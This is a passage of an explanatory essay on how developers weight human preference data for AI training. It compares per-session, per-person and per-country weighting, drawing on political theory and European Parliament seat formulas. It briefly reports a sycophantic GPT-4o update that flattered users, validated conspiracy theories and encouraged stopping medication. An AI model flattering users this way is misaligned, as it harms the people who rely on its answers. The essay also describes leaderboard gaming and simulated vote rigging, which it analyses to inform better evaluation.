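The fourth option is to listen to anyone who chooses to report a problem. The US collects reports of suspected vaccine side effects this way, and the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, invites accounts of harm from algorithms through its *Harm Report*. Dai and colleagues propose similar systems for individual AI products, in which an administrator would collect reports over time and act when a pattern appears. They point to the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which OpenAI's own tests had not flagged. OpenAI noticed the problem after enough users complained online that the model validated conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. These complaints conflicted with the user ratings on which OpenAI had partly trained the update.

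Reports are good for finding problems that nobody thought to test for, but they are a poor basis for weights. People with time, confidence and a large following will report more, and Dai and colleagues note that social media mainly reveals problems that go viral. If one country sends fifty complaints and another sends five, the first might have ten times as much harm, ten times as many users or a better-known reporting form. The vaccine system compares the frequency of reports with an expected baseline and then investigates. An AI developer could do the same, treating reports as evidence about facts rather than as votes.

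### Who decides who decides

Political theorists call the choice of population the boundary problem. In a democracy, the people rule, but they can't vote on who belongs to "the people" until someone has decided who may take part in that vote. Deciding that by a vote would require another electorate, and so on without end. According to the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, very little had been written on the problem before the work of Robert Dahl and a paper by Frederick Whelan in the 1980s. An AI company can escape the regress by choosing a population itself, but then it has to give a reason for its choice.

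One well-known candidate is the all-affected principle, which holds that people should have a say in a decision if it affects their interests. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, point out that the principle could cover every interest or only important ones, and could count actual, probable or merely possible effects. They also argue for a further step, giving people votes in proportion to how much a decision affects them.

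The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that who gets a vote can't depend on who is actually affected by the decision. Lagerspetz (2015) sets out the reasoning in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*. Suppose a city must decide whether to build a road. Building it would affect people next to the site, and not building it would affect people who need the road. If only those actually affected may vote, the city can't draw up the list of voters until it knows the result, so it has to include everyone whom any option could affect. But the city could also spend the money on something else, which might benefit people anywhere. Goodin concluded that, in principle, we should give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything".

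Goodin accepted this conclusion, which many people would take as a reason to reject the principle. He conceded that it may be impractical and suggested looking for arrangements that come close. Lagerspetz replies that the principle was supposed to settle where to draw boundaries, but on Goodin's reading there would ideally be none. The principle also doesn't settle which compromise comes closest. If a vote of all humanity is impossible, a national vote isn't necessarily second best, since the reasons against the larger electorate may also count against the smaller one.

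A further objection is that including unaffected people can do harm. Lagerspetz imagines a decision that affects 1,000 people, with another million also allowed to vote. Goodin's answer was that people without a stake will vote randomly and cancel each other out. But random votes don't cancel out exactly. If a million people vote by tossing a coin, the gap between the two sides will typically be about 1,000 votes, so a unanimous group of 1,000 would still lose about 16% of the time. Unaffected people also don't vote randomly. If 50.1% of the million lean the other way, they outvote the 1,000 by a margin of about 1,000. In preference data, raters with no stake in a question can likewise outvote the few who have one.

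*The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) surveys several ways defenders of the principle can make it less sweeping. Some theorists count only especially important interests, such as being free from domination. Others would give affected people weaker influence than a vote, for example by requiring decision-makers to review the effects on them. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), Goodin suggests that distant people might vote only on the kinds of laws that systematically affect them. He also argues that living near one another mattered only as a proxy for frequent and important interactions, and that it has become a poor one.

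Some critics think participation is the wrong remedy. Anna Stilz argues that a minority with a vote may still lack the numbers to protect its interests. Joseph Carens holds that, on immigration, what a state decides matters more than who takes part in the decision. Laura Valentini, who lived in the UK as a noncitizen during the Brexit referendum, thinks she was owed some influence because she helped sustain the country's institutions, and that being affected was not enough by itself. By similar reasoning, people whose work or data went into an AI model might have a claim as contributors.

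The most useful version for a developer is the modest one that Fung and Gray describe as a tripwire. If a decision harms people's important interests and they have no influence over it, somebody should investigate. A developer can apply this by listing the groups a model affects and marking those with little or no weight in the data. If a company trained a global assistant on PRISM, people living in India would be on that list, since none of the raters lived there. The company might then recruit raters from India, or adopt a rule that protects the interests of people there whatever the raters prefer. The list doesn't show how much weight each group should get, so the developer still has to choose and defend a target population for each type of decision.

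### Preferences that may not deserve to count

The argument so far depends on each rater having a preference worth counting. But raters can be ill-informed, as in the painkiller example. They can also answer without a settled view, or want something that would harm other people.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, measured how often raters contradict themselves. In PRISM, they found 683 cases in which one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of these cases, the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored how harmful prompts were, one rater gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version. Among pairs of prompts the researchers judged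 equivalent, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

These errors did not cancel out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts as 13 points more harmful on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Demographic traits and political views explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't fix it by recruiting from different groups.

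The results don't show that the remaining raters were right. Part of the link between consistency and strictness may be mechanical, since someone who gives every prompt a score of 100 can never be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering improves the reward model. They accept that many comparisons probably reflect stable preferences, especially those with a clear difference in quality. And a person who wavers between two reasonable views of a political answer still provides some information. The researchers would exclude or downweight answers with no preference behind them, but keep many of the wavering ones and interpret them cautiously.

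Preferences that harm others raise a different problem, because the people who hold them may be well informed and consistent. A rater might favor answers that help harass a neighbor who isn't in the dataset. Philosophers also worry about "nosy" preferences, which concern how other people live. Lagerspetz gives the example of a religious fundamentalist who feels harmed by the thought of neighbors in a same-sex relationship. If such feelings count in full, a large group can use its numbers to control the private lives of a small one.

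These are good reasons not to treat every stated preference as authoritative, but somebody still has to decide which preferences to discount, and that person gains influence over the result. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves describe whose judgments count as a political question. A developer that removes raters for holding views it considers wrong has gone back to the extension role, even if it says it is representing the public.

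Some of the three grounds for discounting are easier to abuse than others. A developer can test consistency by repeating questions, without looking at which answer a rater favors. It can test knowledge with questions that have established answers. Deciding that a preference is harmful requires a moral judgment, so a published rule that applies to everyone, such as a ban on helping with harassment, is easier to defend than quietly removing raters. In all three cases, the developer should fix the test before seeing how it changes the winner, and report the result with and without the excluded answers.

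The table matches common questions to a role, a population and a type of weight.

| What the developer wants to know | Role of raters | Whom to ask | What disagreement means | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this answer follow our style guide? | Extension | People trained to apply the guide | Mostly error | By agreement with the designers |
| Is this dose correct? | Evidence about a fact | Pharmacists and doctors | Somebody is wrong | By accuracy |
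| Would people here find this joke offensive? | Evidence about opinion | A representative sample of the community that will hear it | Part of the finding | By share of that community |
| Should the model give its view on a contested political question? | Authority, if the developer agrees to be bound | A random, representative sample of a population chosen in advance | Legitimate; needs a fair decision rule | Equal for each member of the population |
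| Is the model causing harm that we have missed? | Evidence about a fact | Anyone affected who wants to report | A reason to investigate | None; compare reports with a baseline |

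## Counting sessions or counting people

Developers who run a chatbot collect feedback without recruiting anyone, by logging each rating a user gives. Public voting sites gather comparisons in much the same way. In both cases, the first decision in weighting this feedback is whether every session or every person should count equally.

Sessions count equally by default because standard training averages over records, counting each once. A person's weight therefore depends on how often they use the product and how often they leave feedback when they do.

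The second factor favors people with complaints. Suppose a product has 900 satisfied users who rate 1% of their sessions and 100 dissatisfied users who rate 10%, and each has 30 sessions. The satisfied users leave 270 ratings and the dissatisfied users leave 300, so 10% of the users supply 53% of the records.

### How uneven usage is

Anthropic's Economic Index, a regular study of how people use its chatbot Claude, compares each country's use with its working-age population. The result works like an overrepresentation ratio. In September 2025 it was 4.6 for Singapore, 2.9 for Canada, 0.36 for Indonesia, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. If users everywhere rated the same share of their conversations, per-session weighting would give a working-age person in Singapore 23 times the influence of one in Nigeria. Anthropic (2026) reported that income per person explains much of the difference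 in use between countries.

A country can have a large total weight in feedback data even when most of its people have almost none. India accounted for 5.8% of Claude conversations in a week of November 2025, second only to the US, but Anthropic ranked it 101st of 116 countries in use per working-age person. Maharashtra, Tamil Nadu, Karnataka and Delhi together produced more than half of India's use. Software work made up 45.2% of India's tasks, the highest share of any country. A reward model trained on this feedback would reflect the preferences of Indian software engineers much more than those of other Indians.

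Those figures count conversations with one product, whereas Microsoft (2026) estimates how many people use any generative AI. In the first quarter of 2026, 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North used it, compared with 15.4% in the Global South. In the second quarter, the rate was 64.3% in Singapore and 13.4% in Thailand, according to Microsoft figures that the Thai news site RYT9 reported in September 2026. Even if each user counted once and users in both countries were equally likely to leave feedback, working-age Singaporeans would have, on average, almost five times as much influence as working-age Thais.

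Chatbot companies rarely publish how much feedback comes from their heaviest users, but voting sites offer some evidence. On Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, visitors write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes cast there between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models that never changed. The most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes, so each had, on average, about 28 times the influence of a voter in the other 99%. These numbers are approximate because the researchers identified voters by network address, and an office may share one address while one person may use several.

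Summary figures can hide this kind of concentration. *3D Arena* (2025) describes a voting site for AI-generated 3D models with 8,096 users and 123,243 votes. Only 3.7% of users cast more than 50 votes, and *3D Arena* concludes that a few "super voters" do not dominate. But based on the published figures, those 3.7% could have cast anything from an eighth to almost two thirds of all votes. The site's operators could settle the question by reporting the group's share of the votes.

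### Should heavy users count for more?

The best argument for counting sessions is that people who use an assistant more rely on it more. Someone who consults it 20 times a day feels every change in it more often than someone who opens it once a month. As Dai notes, if AI affects people largely through its users, usage data are critical to measuring its impact. Sessions also reflect the mix of tasks people bring to the product. In the three-country example, a developer who picks X satisfies users in 65.4% of sessions, and a company that wants as many satisfactory sessions as possible has no reason to prefer the per-person figure.

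A statistical argument for counting sessions is less convincing. The Stanford course lists low variance as an advantage of weighting people by volume, since this makes full use of the data. That holds if each additional comparison adds information, such as a verdict on a new kind of prompt. In the example, each rater always gives the same verdict, so the extra comparisons add nothing. If every rater supplied exactly their country's average number of comparisons, weighting by session would be only as precise as polling 804 equally weighted raters, while weighting by person would be as precise as polling all 1,000.

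The main objection to counting sessions is that how much people use an AI depends on many things besides how much they rely on it, including income, language, internet access and free time. A paying subscriber can often have more sessions than someone on a free plan, so weighting by session partly weights people by what they can afford. The Stanford course gives the example of an AI assistant that learns from reviews of conference papers. A professor with little teaching writes 800 words per review, while a postdoc with a 60-hour week writes 400 at midnight. The professor's longer reviews may reflect spare time more than expertise.

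Unequal use can also reinforce itself. If the assistant learns mostly from the professor, it serves the professor better, and the postdoc may stop using it and drop out of the data. In the Stanford course's model of this loop, a 10% advantage could grow to 40% in 15 rounds, but only if quality rises more than proportionally with data. If returns diminish, as they often do in machine learning, the gap could shrink instead, as long as the light users keep using the product. Users who leave have no weight, like people who never joined.

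Frequency is also a poor measure of importance. One question about chest pain can matter more to a person than 100 requests for recipes.

Heavy users may also have different standards. Chen and colleagues compared votes on the same pairs of models in the same month and found that people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.6 percentage points more likely than others to call both answers bad. A developer can check for such differences by computing results both per session and per person. The choice of unit matters little unless the results differ. In that case, sessions are the better unit for questions about tasks, such as how to format code, and people are the better unit for questions about how a model should treat its users or discuss their values.

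### Dividing, capping and weighting by type of prompt

To count people equally, a developer divides the weight of each comparison by the number of comparisons its rater supplied. In the example, where raters in Large, Middle and Small supply an average of 5, 14 and 3 comparisons, this lowers support for X from 65.4% to 60.0%. But someone who clicked once, perhaps by accident, then has as much total weight as someone who made 500 careful choices.

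A cap is a compromise in which the developer counts at most a fixed number of comparisons per rater, either by drawing that many at random or by scaling down the weights of all the rater's comparisons. Scaling keeps a wider range of prompts. The table shows the effect of caps in the example, assuming every rater supplies exactly their country's average number of comparisons.

| Cap per rater | Comparisons counted | Weight of Large | Weight of Middle | Weight of Small | Support for X |
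|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 10.0% | 84.0% | 6.0% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 7,600 | 13.2% | 78.9% | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| 5 | 4,600 | 21.7% | 65.2% | 13.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 3,000 | 20.0% | 60.0% | 20.0% | 60.0% |

A cap of five gives the same 60.0% as per-person weighting, although the weights differ. It cuts Middle's raters to five comparisons each, the same number as Large's raters. Middle has three times as many raters as Large, so it gets three times the weight, as it does under per-person weighting, and the average of Middle's 70% and Large's 30% is 60%. Small's raters still have too little weight because they supply only three comparisons each, but this doesn't change the result because 60% of them also prefer X. If 90% of them preferred X, per-person weighting would give 66.0% and the cap of five would give 63.9%.

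For its June report, which linked survey answers to Claude use, Anthropic (2026) capped its sample at 20 sessions per person and excluded people with fewer than five, to reduce noise. A developer could apply the same limits to feedback, although Anthropic's data were usage records rather than comparisons. A minimum removes light users altogether, however. In the example, a minimum of five would exclude everyone in the country Small, but support for X would stay at 60.0%, so a developer who looked only at that figure would not notice the exclusion.

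Even perfect per-person weighting counts only people who leave feedback. Of the 900 satisfied users in the earlier example, about 234 would leave at least one rating over 30 sessions, compared with about 96 of the 100 dissatisfied users. Counting each of these people once reduces the dissatisfied group's share of the feedback from 53% to 29%, but the group is only 10% of users. Closing the rest of the gap requires correcting for who leaves feedback.

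Weighting by prompt type adjusts for an imbalance in what people ask. The developer sets a target share for each type and divides it by the actual share to get the weight. If health questions make up 5% of comparisons and the target is 20%, each health comparison gets a weight of four, and every other comparison gets about 0.84. The actual shares depend partly on when the developer collects the data. In Anthropic's June report, personal conversations rose from around 35% of the total on weekdays to just under 50% on weekends.

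A prompt's type is a poor indicator of who wrote it. Managers made up 23% of the people in Anthropic's survey, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Giving management prompts more weight would therefore not reliably give managers more influence. It could also multiply the influence of a few enthusiasts if they write most of those prompts. A developer can limit this by dividing each type's weight equally among its raters, so that everyone who asks about health, for example, has the same influence on health answers.

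### What OpenAI learned from thumbs up and thumbs down

Counting people rather than sessions would probably not have solved the problem behind the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how much they used it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and trusted the user data. It later said the launch was "the wrong call".

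In its first public statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A thumbs-up records how a user felt about an answer when they read it. If most people enjoy agreement in the moment, counting each person once will still reward flattery. OpenAI did not publish figures on how ratings were distributed among users. Heavy users may have made the problem worse, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they did.

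OpenAI responded by saying it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and block releases over behavior problems even when user tests looked good. It also planned an optional trial phase for users who want to give feedback before a launch. These volunteers may notice problems that button ratings don't reveal, but they select themselves, so their views can't be treated as the views of all users.

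Thumb ratings have another weakness, because users judge a single answer against their own standard, which can change. Arena voters made a similar judgment when they declared both answers bad. Chen and colleagues found that the share who did so rose by 1.7 points a month between May 2023 and August 2024, for the same pairs of unchanged models. Individual voters became harsher over time, and later newcomers arrived with higher standards than earlier ones. But among voters who picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024.

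A developer who pools years of thumb ratings therefore mixes different standards and gives the most weight to the busiest months. Repeatedly collecting ratings of a few unchanged models can help correct for the shift in standards. When Chen and colleagues used other models' results to adjust for this drift, the average monthly rise fell from 1.4 points to 0.2.

### Public voting sites

LMArena turns its votes into a public ranking of models, which buyers and developers follow closely. The argument that people who use a system more also rely on it more is weak here, because many visitors come to test models. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a similar site run by the French government, warns that voters tend to be already interested in AI and may write shorter, simpler prompts than they would in everyday use.

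The voters are also far from representative of internet users. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examined 600 conversations from a public collection of Arena data. English accounted for 76.3% of them, compared with an estimated 25.9% of internet users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared once each. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) reports that a later release of 135,634 votes, from April to July 2025, covers 126 languages. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports that the four most common prompt languages in that release were English, Polish, Russian and Chinese. Polish has far fewer speakers than Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, so its high rank reflects who found the site more than who uses AI.

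*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) shows that removing a tiny fraction of the votes can change which model ranks first. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) built a separate ranking for each of 115 active users. On average, these rankings had a correlation of 0.43 with the global ranking under one scoring method and 0.04 under another. Part of this disagreement is probably noise, since one person's votes cover few pairs of models. The large difference between the methods also suggests that individual rankings are fragile.

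The votes influence how companies build models as well as how buyers choose them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could test several versions privately and withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Training on Arena data could greatly improve a model's results on a test built from Arena prompts. When a company optimizes for the ranking, Arena's voters therefore influence a product that many other people use.

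Someone could also flood the site with votes. In simulations without defenses, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that roughly a thousand votes could shift a leading model's position. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that only hundreds were needed in a simulation with about 1.7 million historical votes. Neither study changed the live ranking, and the site's operators said at the time that they knew of no real attempt to manipulate it.

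The operators already had bot detection and limits on how fast people could vote, and they worked with the first research team to add logins and further checks. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) notes that they have also adjusted the ranking for answer length and formatting. This reduces the advantage of long, neatly formatted answers, but each remaining vote still counts once, whoever cast it.

Outsiders can't easily check whether the pool of voters has changed. As of September 2026, the latest public release covered votes from April to July 2025. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) treats each vote as a separate user because the Arena data it uses do not identify voters. Without identifiers, nobody can weight the votes by person. The older log that Chen and colleagues used includes scrambled voter identifiers, so an operator can allow this kind of analysis without publishing names.

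### What accounts and identity checks can fix

Accounts let a developer connect sessions to people, which makes dividing and capping possible. But people can distort per-person weighting by opening fake accounts. Suppose one person in the three-country example casts 1,000 extra votes for Y from a single account. Per-session support for X falls from 65.4% to 59.5%, while per-person support hardly changes, at 59.9%. If someone instead opens 200 accounts and casts one vote for Y from each, per-session support falls only to 64.1%, but per-person support drops to 50.0%. A developer who switches from counting sessions to counting people should therefore make it harder to open accounts.

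Requiring a login tied to an email address, phone number or social media profile makes each extra account harder to get. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* also suggests limiting each account's activity, for example to that of the median user, and giving repeated prompts less weight. A limit at the median would also restrict the more active half of honest users, even if its purpose is security. None of these measures can stop someone from hiring real people to vote.

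Some people will also behave differently or stay away once a check removes their anonymity, especially if they ask about their health, their politics or their employer. Stricter checks, such as official identity documents, make duplicate accounts harder to create but exclude people who lack the documents or don't want to link them to their prompts. A family or workplace that shares an account still counts as one person. To see who drops out, a developer can introduce the check for a random half of visitors and compare the languages, countries and verdicts of the two groups.

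A verified account shows, at best, that its holder is a distinct person. Verification doesn't make account holders representative of their country or bring people who don't use the product into the data. Even if every account in Singapore and Thailand belonged to exactly one person, the difference in adoption would remain, and the developer would still have to decide how much weight to give each country.

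## Dividing weight between countries

A developer who has decided how to count people within each country still has to decide how much weight to give each country. In the three-country example, this choice determines whether X or Y wins. Founders of federations and parliaments have faced the same choice for centuries, and most of the useful arguments come from them.

### Equal people or equal countries

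Per-capita weighting rests on the idea that a border shouldn't change how much a person counts. People in Large and Small use the same model, and a developer who gives a person in one country more influence than a person in the other owes them a reason.

Per-capita results also don't depend on where the borders are. Suppose Large splits into ten countries of 100 million people each, nobody moves or changes their mind, and 30% of the raters in each new country prefer X. The per-capita result is still 33.9%. The per-country result drops from 53.3% to 35.8%, and X loses its majority, because ten of the twelve countries now favor Y.

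The usual objection to per-capita weighting is that small countries have almost no influence. Small has 0.9% of the weight, so if its people went from unanimous opposition to unanimous support, total support would rise by less than one percentage point. They could lose even on questions that matter mainly to them, such as how the model should write their language. But a minority of 10 million people inside Large would have the same problem, so the objection applies to outvoted groups in general. If the model can adapt to the user's country, the developer can follow Small's results for users there and avoid most of the conflict.

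Supporters of per-country weighting see each country as a community with its own laws, institutions and customs. The United Nations General Assembly gives each member country one vote, so Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with about 1.46 billion. A developer could argue that a model for the whole world should be acceptable in as many societies as possible, and that an answer people like in most countries is a safer default than one people like in only a few very populous countries.

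Governments have also conceded equal votes to reach agreement with each other. When the American states formed a union, the larger ones accepted a Senate with two seats per state in exchange for a House with seats based on population. An AI developer, however, doesn't need to persuade any country to join, and its raters aren't delegates of their governments. Weighting countries equally also gives a person in Small 100 times the influence of a person in Large.

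### The European Parliament's compromise

The European Parliament uses an intermediate rule. The Treaty on European Union limits the Parliament to 751 members, guarantees each member state at least six seats, allows none more than 96, and requires the allocation to be "degressively proportional", meaning that a larger state is entitled to more seats than a smaller one, but each of its members represents more people.

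The table shows five of the 27 member states in the 2024–2029 Parliament, which has 720 seats. The populations are the EU's official figures for 2023, as used in *Power Compromise* (Pukelsheim and Grimmett, 2024). The last column is each state's share of the seats divided by its share of the population.

| Member state | Population | Seats | Inhabitants per seat | Overrepresentation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
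| Germany (largest) | 83,203,320 | 96 | 866,701 | 0.72 |
| France | 67,842,582 | 81 | 837,563 | 0.74 |
| Netherlands | 17,734,036 | 31 | 572,066 | 1.09 |
| Denmark | 5,864,667 | 15 | 390,978 | 1.59 |
| Malta (smallest) | 520,971 | 6 | 86,829 | 7.16 |

Someone in Malta has ten times the representation of someone in Germany. Germany has 160 times Malta's population and 16 times its seats.

Parliament justified the rule in 2007 as a form of solidarity, in which the more populous states "agree to be under-represented" so that the others can be represented better. The rule is also practical, because under strict proportionality Malta would get 0.84 of a seat, and a single member could represent only one of the country's parties.

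Both reasons are weaker for preference data. The governments of the larger states agreed to the treaty, but nobody in Large agreed to count for less in a dataset. The larger states also have more influence in the Council, where national governments vote, because most decisions there need the support of 55% of the states, representing 65% of the population. An amendment in Parltrack's *62 Amendments of Paulo RANGEL related to 2023/2104(INL)* states that any seat allocation system "has to be considered together with the voting system in the Council". A developer with a single training signal has no equivalent of the Council to offset the lower weight given to people in larger countries.

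The practical problem can be solved differently in a dataset, because the number of raters from a country and their total weight can differ. A developer can recruit enough people in Small to capture a range of views, then weight their answers in proportion to Small's population. The European Parliament's *A permanent system for seat allocation in the EP* (2024) makes a similar separation for elections by proposing "proportional completion", which would keep degressive proportionality while giving voters across the Union equal influence.

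### Two formulas for the seats

The treaty doesn't say how steeply representation should fall as population rises, and infinitely many formulas would satisfy it. In 2011 a group of mathematicians and a political scientist met in Cambridge to recommend one. Grimmett, Laslier and colleagues (2011), in *The Allocation Between the EU Member States of the Seats in the European Parliament*, set out their proposal, the Cambridge Compromise:

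1. Give every state five base seats.
2. Divide its population by a fixed number, the divisor, and add the result.
3. Round up, so that even the smallest state gets six seats.
4. Reduce any result above 96 to 96.
5. Adjust the divisor until the seats add up to the size of the Parliament.

For a Parliament of 720, the divisor is 754,000. Malta's share is 5 + 0.7 = 5.7, which rounds up to six seats. Germany's is 5 + 110.3 = 115.3, well over the maximum of 96, so it gets 96. France, with 15 million fewer people, gets 95.

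The Power Compromise, which Pukelsheim and Grimmett recommend for now, avoids this crowding at the top by raising each state's population to the power 0.8095, which shrinks large populations proportionally more than small ones. Germany's 83.2 million inhabitants become 2,578,421 "adjusted units", about 3% of the original number, and Malta's 520,971 become 42,439, about 8%. Each state then gets four base seats plus one for every 28,321 units, rounded up. The exponent brings Germany to 96 seats, the base brings Malta to six, and the divisor makes the total 720.

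| | Germany | France | Austria | Malta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Compromise | 96 | 95 | 17 | 6 |
| Power Compromise | 96 | 82 | 19 | 6 |
| Actual seats, 2024–2029 | 96 | 81 | 20 | 6 |

The Cambridge Compromise would move 33 of the actual seats between states, and the Power Compromise would move seven. The smaller change makes the Power Compromise easier for governments to accept but not fairer, since the actual seats were themselves decided by bargaining. Its units are also hard to explain. Pukelsheim and Grimmett ask whether they count 8% of Malta's citizens or 8% of each citizen, and conclude that neither reading helps. The Cambridge formula is easier to follow and closer to equality between people, except that its cap gives Germany far fewer seats than the rest of the formula would. A briefing for the European Parliament (2024) suggests letting the total number of seats vary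 so that the limit of 96 doesn't further disadvantage the largest state.

Rounding to whole seats can also break degressive proportionality. Grimmett and colleagues imagine five states with between 10.0 and 11.3 million people each sharing 105 seats. If each state gets 21, members from larger states represent more people than members from smaller ones, as the rule requires. But if there is one more seat, it has to go to the largest state, Greece, whose members then represent 513,869 people each, fewer than Belgium's 516,186. They therefore recommended testing for degressive proportionality before rounding, and the EU has since adopted that definition. Weights for AI feedback don't have to be whole numbers, so developers need to round only when they decide how many raters to recruit.

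### A permanent formula is still missing

Parliament has never adopted either formula. In a resolution published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2024), it acknowledged that past allocations were negotiated politically and did not automatically comply with degressive proportionality. Andrew Duff, who led Parliament's work on the issue in 2011, wrote in Verfassungsblog (2024) that members trade seats "often in an unseemly fashion" as part of wider EU bargaining.

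In September 2023 the European Council, made up mainly of national leaders, asked Parliament to propose an "objective, fair, durable and transparent" method for allocating its seats by the end of 2026. Four months later, a committee of the European Parliament (2024) produced a draft law that had the word "placeholder" in place of a formula. In the draft, the committee favored a mix of base seats, seats by population and seats by the square root of population. It also noted complaints that the Cambridge Compromise would take seats from medium-sized states.

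The matter was still open in October 2025, when the European Parliament's *Institutional consequences of the EU enlargement negotiations* (2025) again called for progress on a permanent mechanism. A study, *Multistep Algorithm for Seat Allocation in the European Parliament* (2025), came out the same month. In May 2026, less than eight months before the deadline, the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026) still described the committee's work as "ongoing reflections".

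Parliament must also propose the seat numbers for 2029–2034, if possible by the end of 2027. Subotić and Dimitrov (2026), in *Impact of Western Balkan Accession on the European Parliament*, expect political bargaining to settle the numbers if new members join. The European Council must approve any allocation unanimously, so each government can block a formula that would reduce its seats. A developer will find it easier to choose a formula for weighting countries before it knows which answers the formula will favor.

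### What degressive weights do to X and Y

A developer can compromise between per-capita and per-country weights in two ways. It can make each country's weight proportional to its population raised to a power between 0 and 1. An exponent of 1 gives per-capita weights, an exponent of 0 gives per-country weights, and an exponent of 0.5 gives weights proportional to the square root of population. It can also give each country the same base weight and divide the remaining weight in proportion to population.

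| Rule | Weight of Large | Weight of Middle | Weight of Small | Support for X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per country (exponent 0) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 53.3% |
| Exponent of about 0.14 | 44.1% | 32.3% | 23.6% | 50.0% |
| Square root (exponent 0.5) | 70.6% | 22.3% | 7.1% | 41.0% |
| 10% for each country, 70% by population | 73.1% | 16.3% | 10.6% | 39.7% |
| Exponent 0.8095, no base | 84.8% | 13.2% | 2.0% | 35.9% |
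| Per capita (exponent 1) | 90.1% | 9.0% | 0.9% | 33.9% |

Under the square-root rule, each country's weight is proportional to the square root of its population in millions, which is 31.6 for Large, 10 for Middle and 3.2 for Small. Under the rule with a base, the three countries share 30% of the weight equally, so Large gets 10% plus 70% of its 90.1% population share.

X wins if the exponent is below about 0.14, and Y wins from there up to 1. At an exponent of 0.14, a person in Small has 54 times the influence of a person in Large. With a base weight instead, X could win only if about 83% of the total weight were split equally between the countries. The exact form of a moderate compromise therefore doesn't affect the winner in this case. If the country results were closer together, the choice of exponent could decide the winner, and a developer should report the results for the whole range.

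### Penrose's square-root law

People who defend square-root weights often cite a law that the British psychiatrist and mathematician Lionel Penrose published in 1946. Penrose considered a world assembly in which each country casts one block vote, following the majority of its citizens. He wanted to give every citizen in the world the same chance of deciding the outcome.

A citizen can decide the national vote only if everyone else splits evenly. If each of the others is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the rest, the chance of an even split is about 0.8 divided by the square root of their number. That is one in 4,000 in a country of 10 million and one in 40,000 in a country of 1,000 million. Large has 100 times as many people as Small, but its citizens are only ten times less likely to decide their national vote. To make up for this, Large's block vote must be ten times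 as likely as Small's to decide the assembly's vote. In general, a country's power in the assembly should be proportional to the square root of its population.

A country's voting power can differ from its weight, however. With square-root weights, Large has 70.6% of the votes in a three-country assembly, so it wins every simple-majority vote and the others have no power. The Jagiellonian Compromise, a proposal for the EU's Council, therefore combines square-root weights with a requirement that about 62% of the total weight support a decision. At that threshold, each state's power roughly matches its weight in a union of 27 states.

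The law doesn't apply to preference data in which every rater counts individually. The 30% of Large's raters who prefer X add to the total for X, whereas in Penrose's assembly Large's whole vote would go to the majority's choice. One person's influence is the country's weight divided by its population, so equal influence requires weights proportional to population. Square-root weights would give a person in Small ten times the influence of a person in Large, which is the kind of inequality Penrose wanted to remove. Training may later magnify the overall majority, but only after all the raters' judgments have been added together, so it doesn't turn countries into voting blocks.

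Penrose's law could apply again if a developer reduced each country's comparisons to a single verdict and then combined the verdicts. In the example, Large would vote for Y, and Middle and Small for X. But Penrose's calculation also assumes that people vote like independent coin tosses, and real voters influence one another and respond to the same events. In 2004 the political scientists and statisticians Andrew Gelman, Jonathan Katz and Joseph Bafumi tested this assumption on US and European elections and rejected it. They found that the chance of casting a decisive vote falls roughly in proportion to the number of voters, much faster than Penrose's square root implies. Their results suggest that a country's voting power should be close to proportional to its population even when it votes as a block. Penrose's law therefore doesn't justify square-root weights, though a developer may still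 choose them as a compromise between weighting people equally and weighting countries equally.

### How international surveys handle it

Survey researchers routinely combine countries, and they use both conventions. The European Social Survey gives every respondent a population weight proportional to their country's population aged 15 and over divided by its number of respondents. Analysts apply this weight when they combine countries, so that a large country with a small sample still counts in proportion to its population. The weight doesn't change a single country's result, because it is the same for everyone there.

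The AmericasBarometer, which surveys countries in Latin America, the Caribbean and North America, gives each country equal weight when it combines their results. Its standard weight scales every national sample to 1,500 respondents, so Uruguay's 3.4 million people count as much as Brazil's 213 million in a regional average.

Researchers weight countries differently because they are asking different questions. Population weights estimate the share of people in a region who hold a view. Equal weights estimate the average level of support across countries, which is useful for comparing political systems when each country counts as one case. In the running example, it is true both that 33.9% of people prefer X and that average national support for X is 53.3%.

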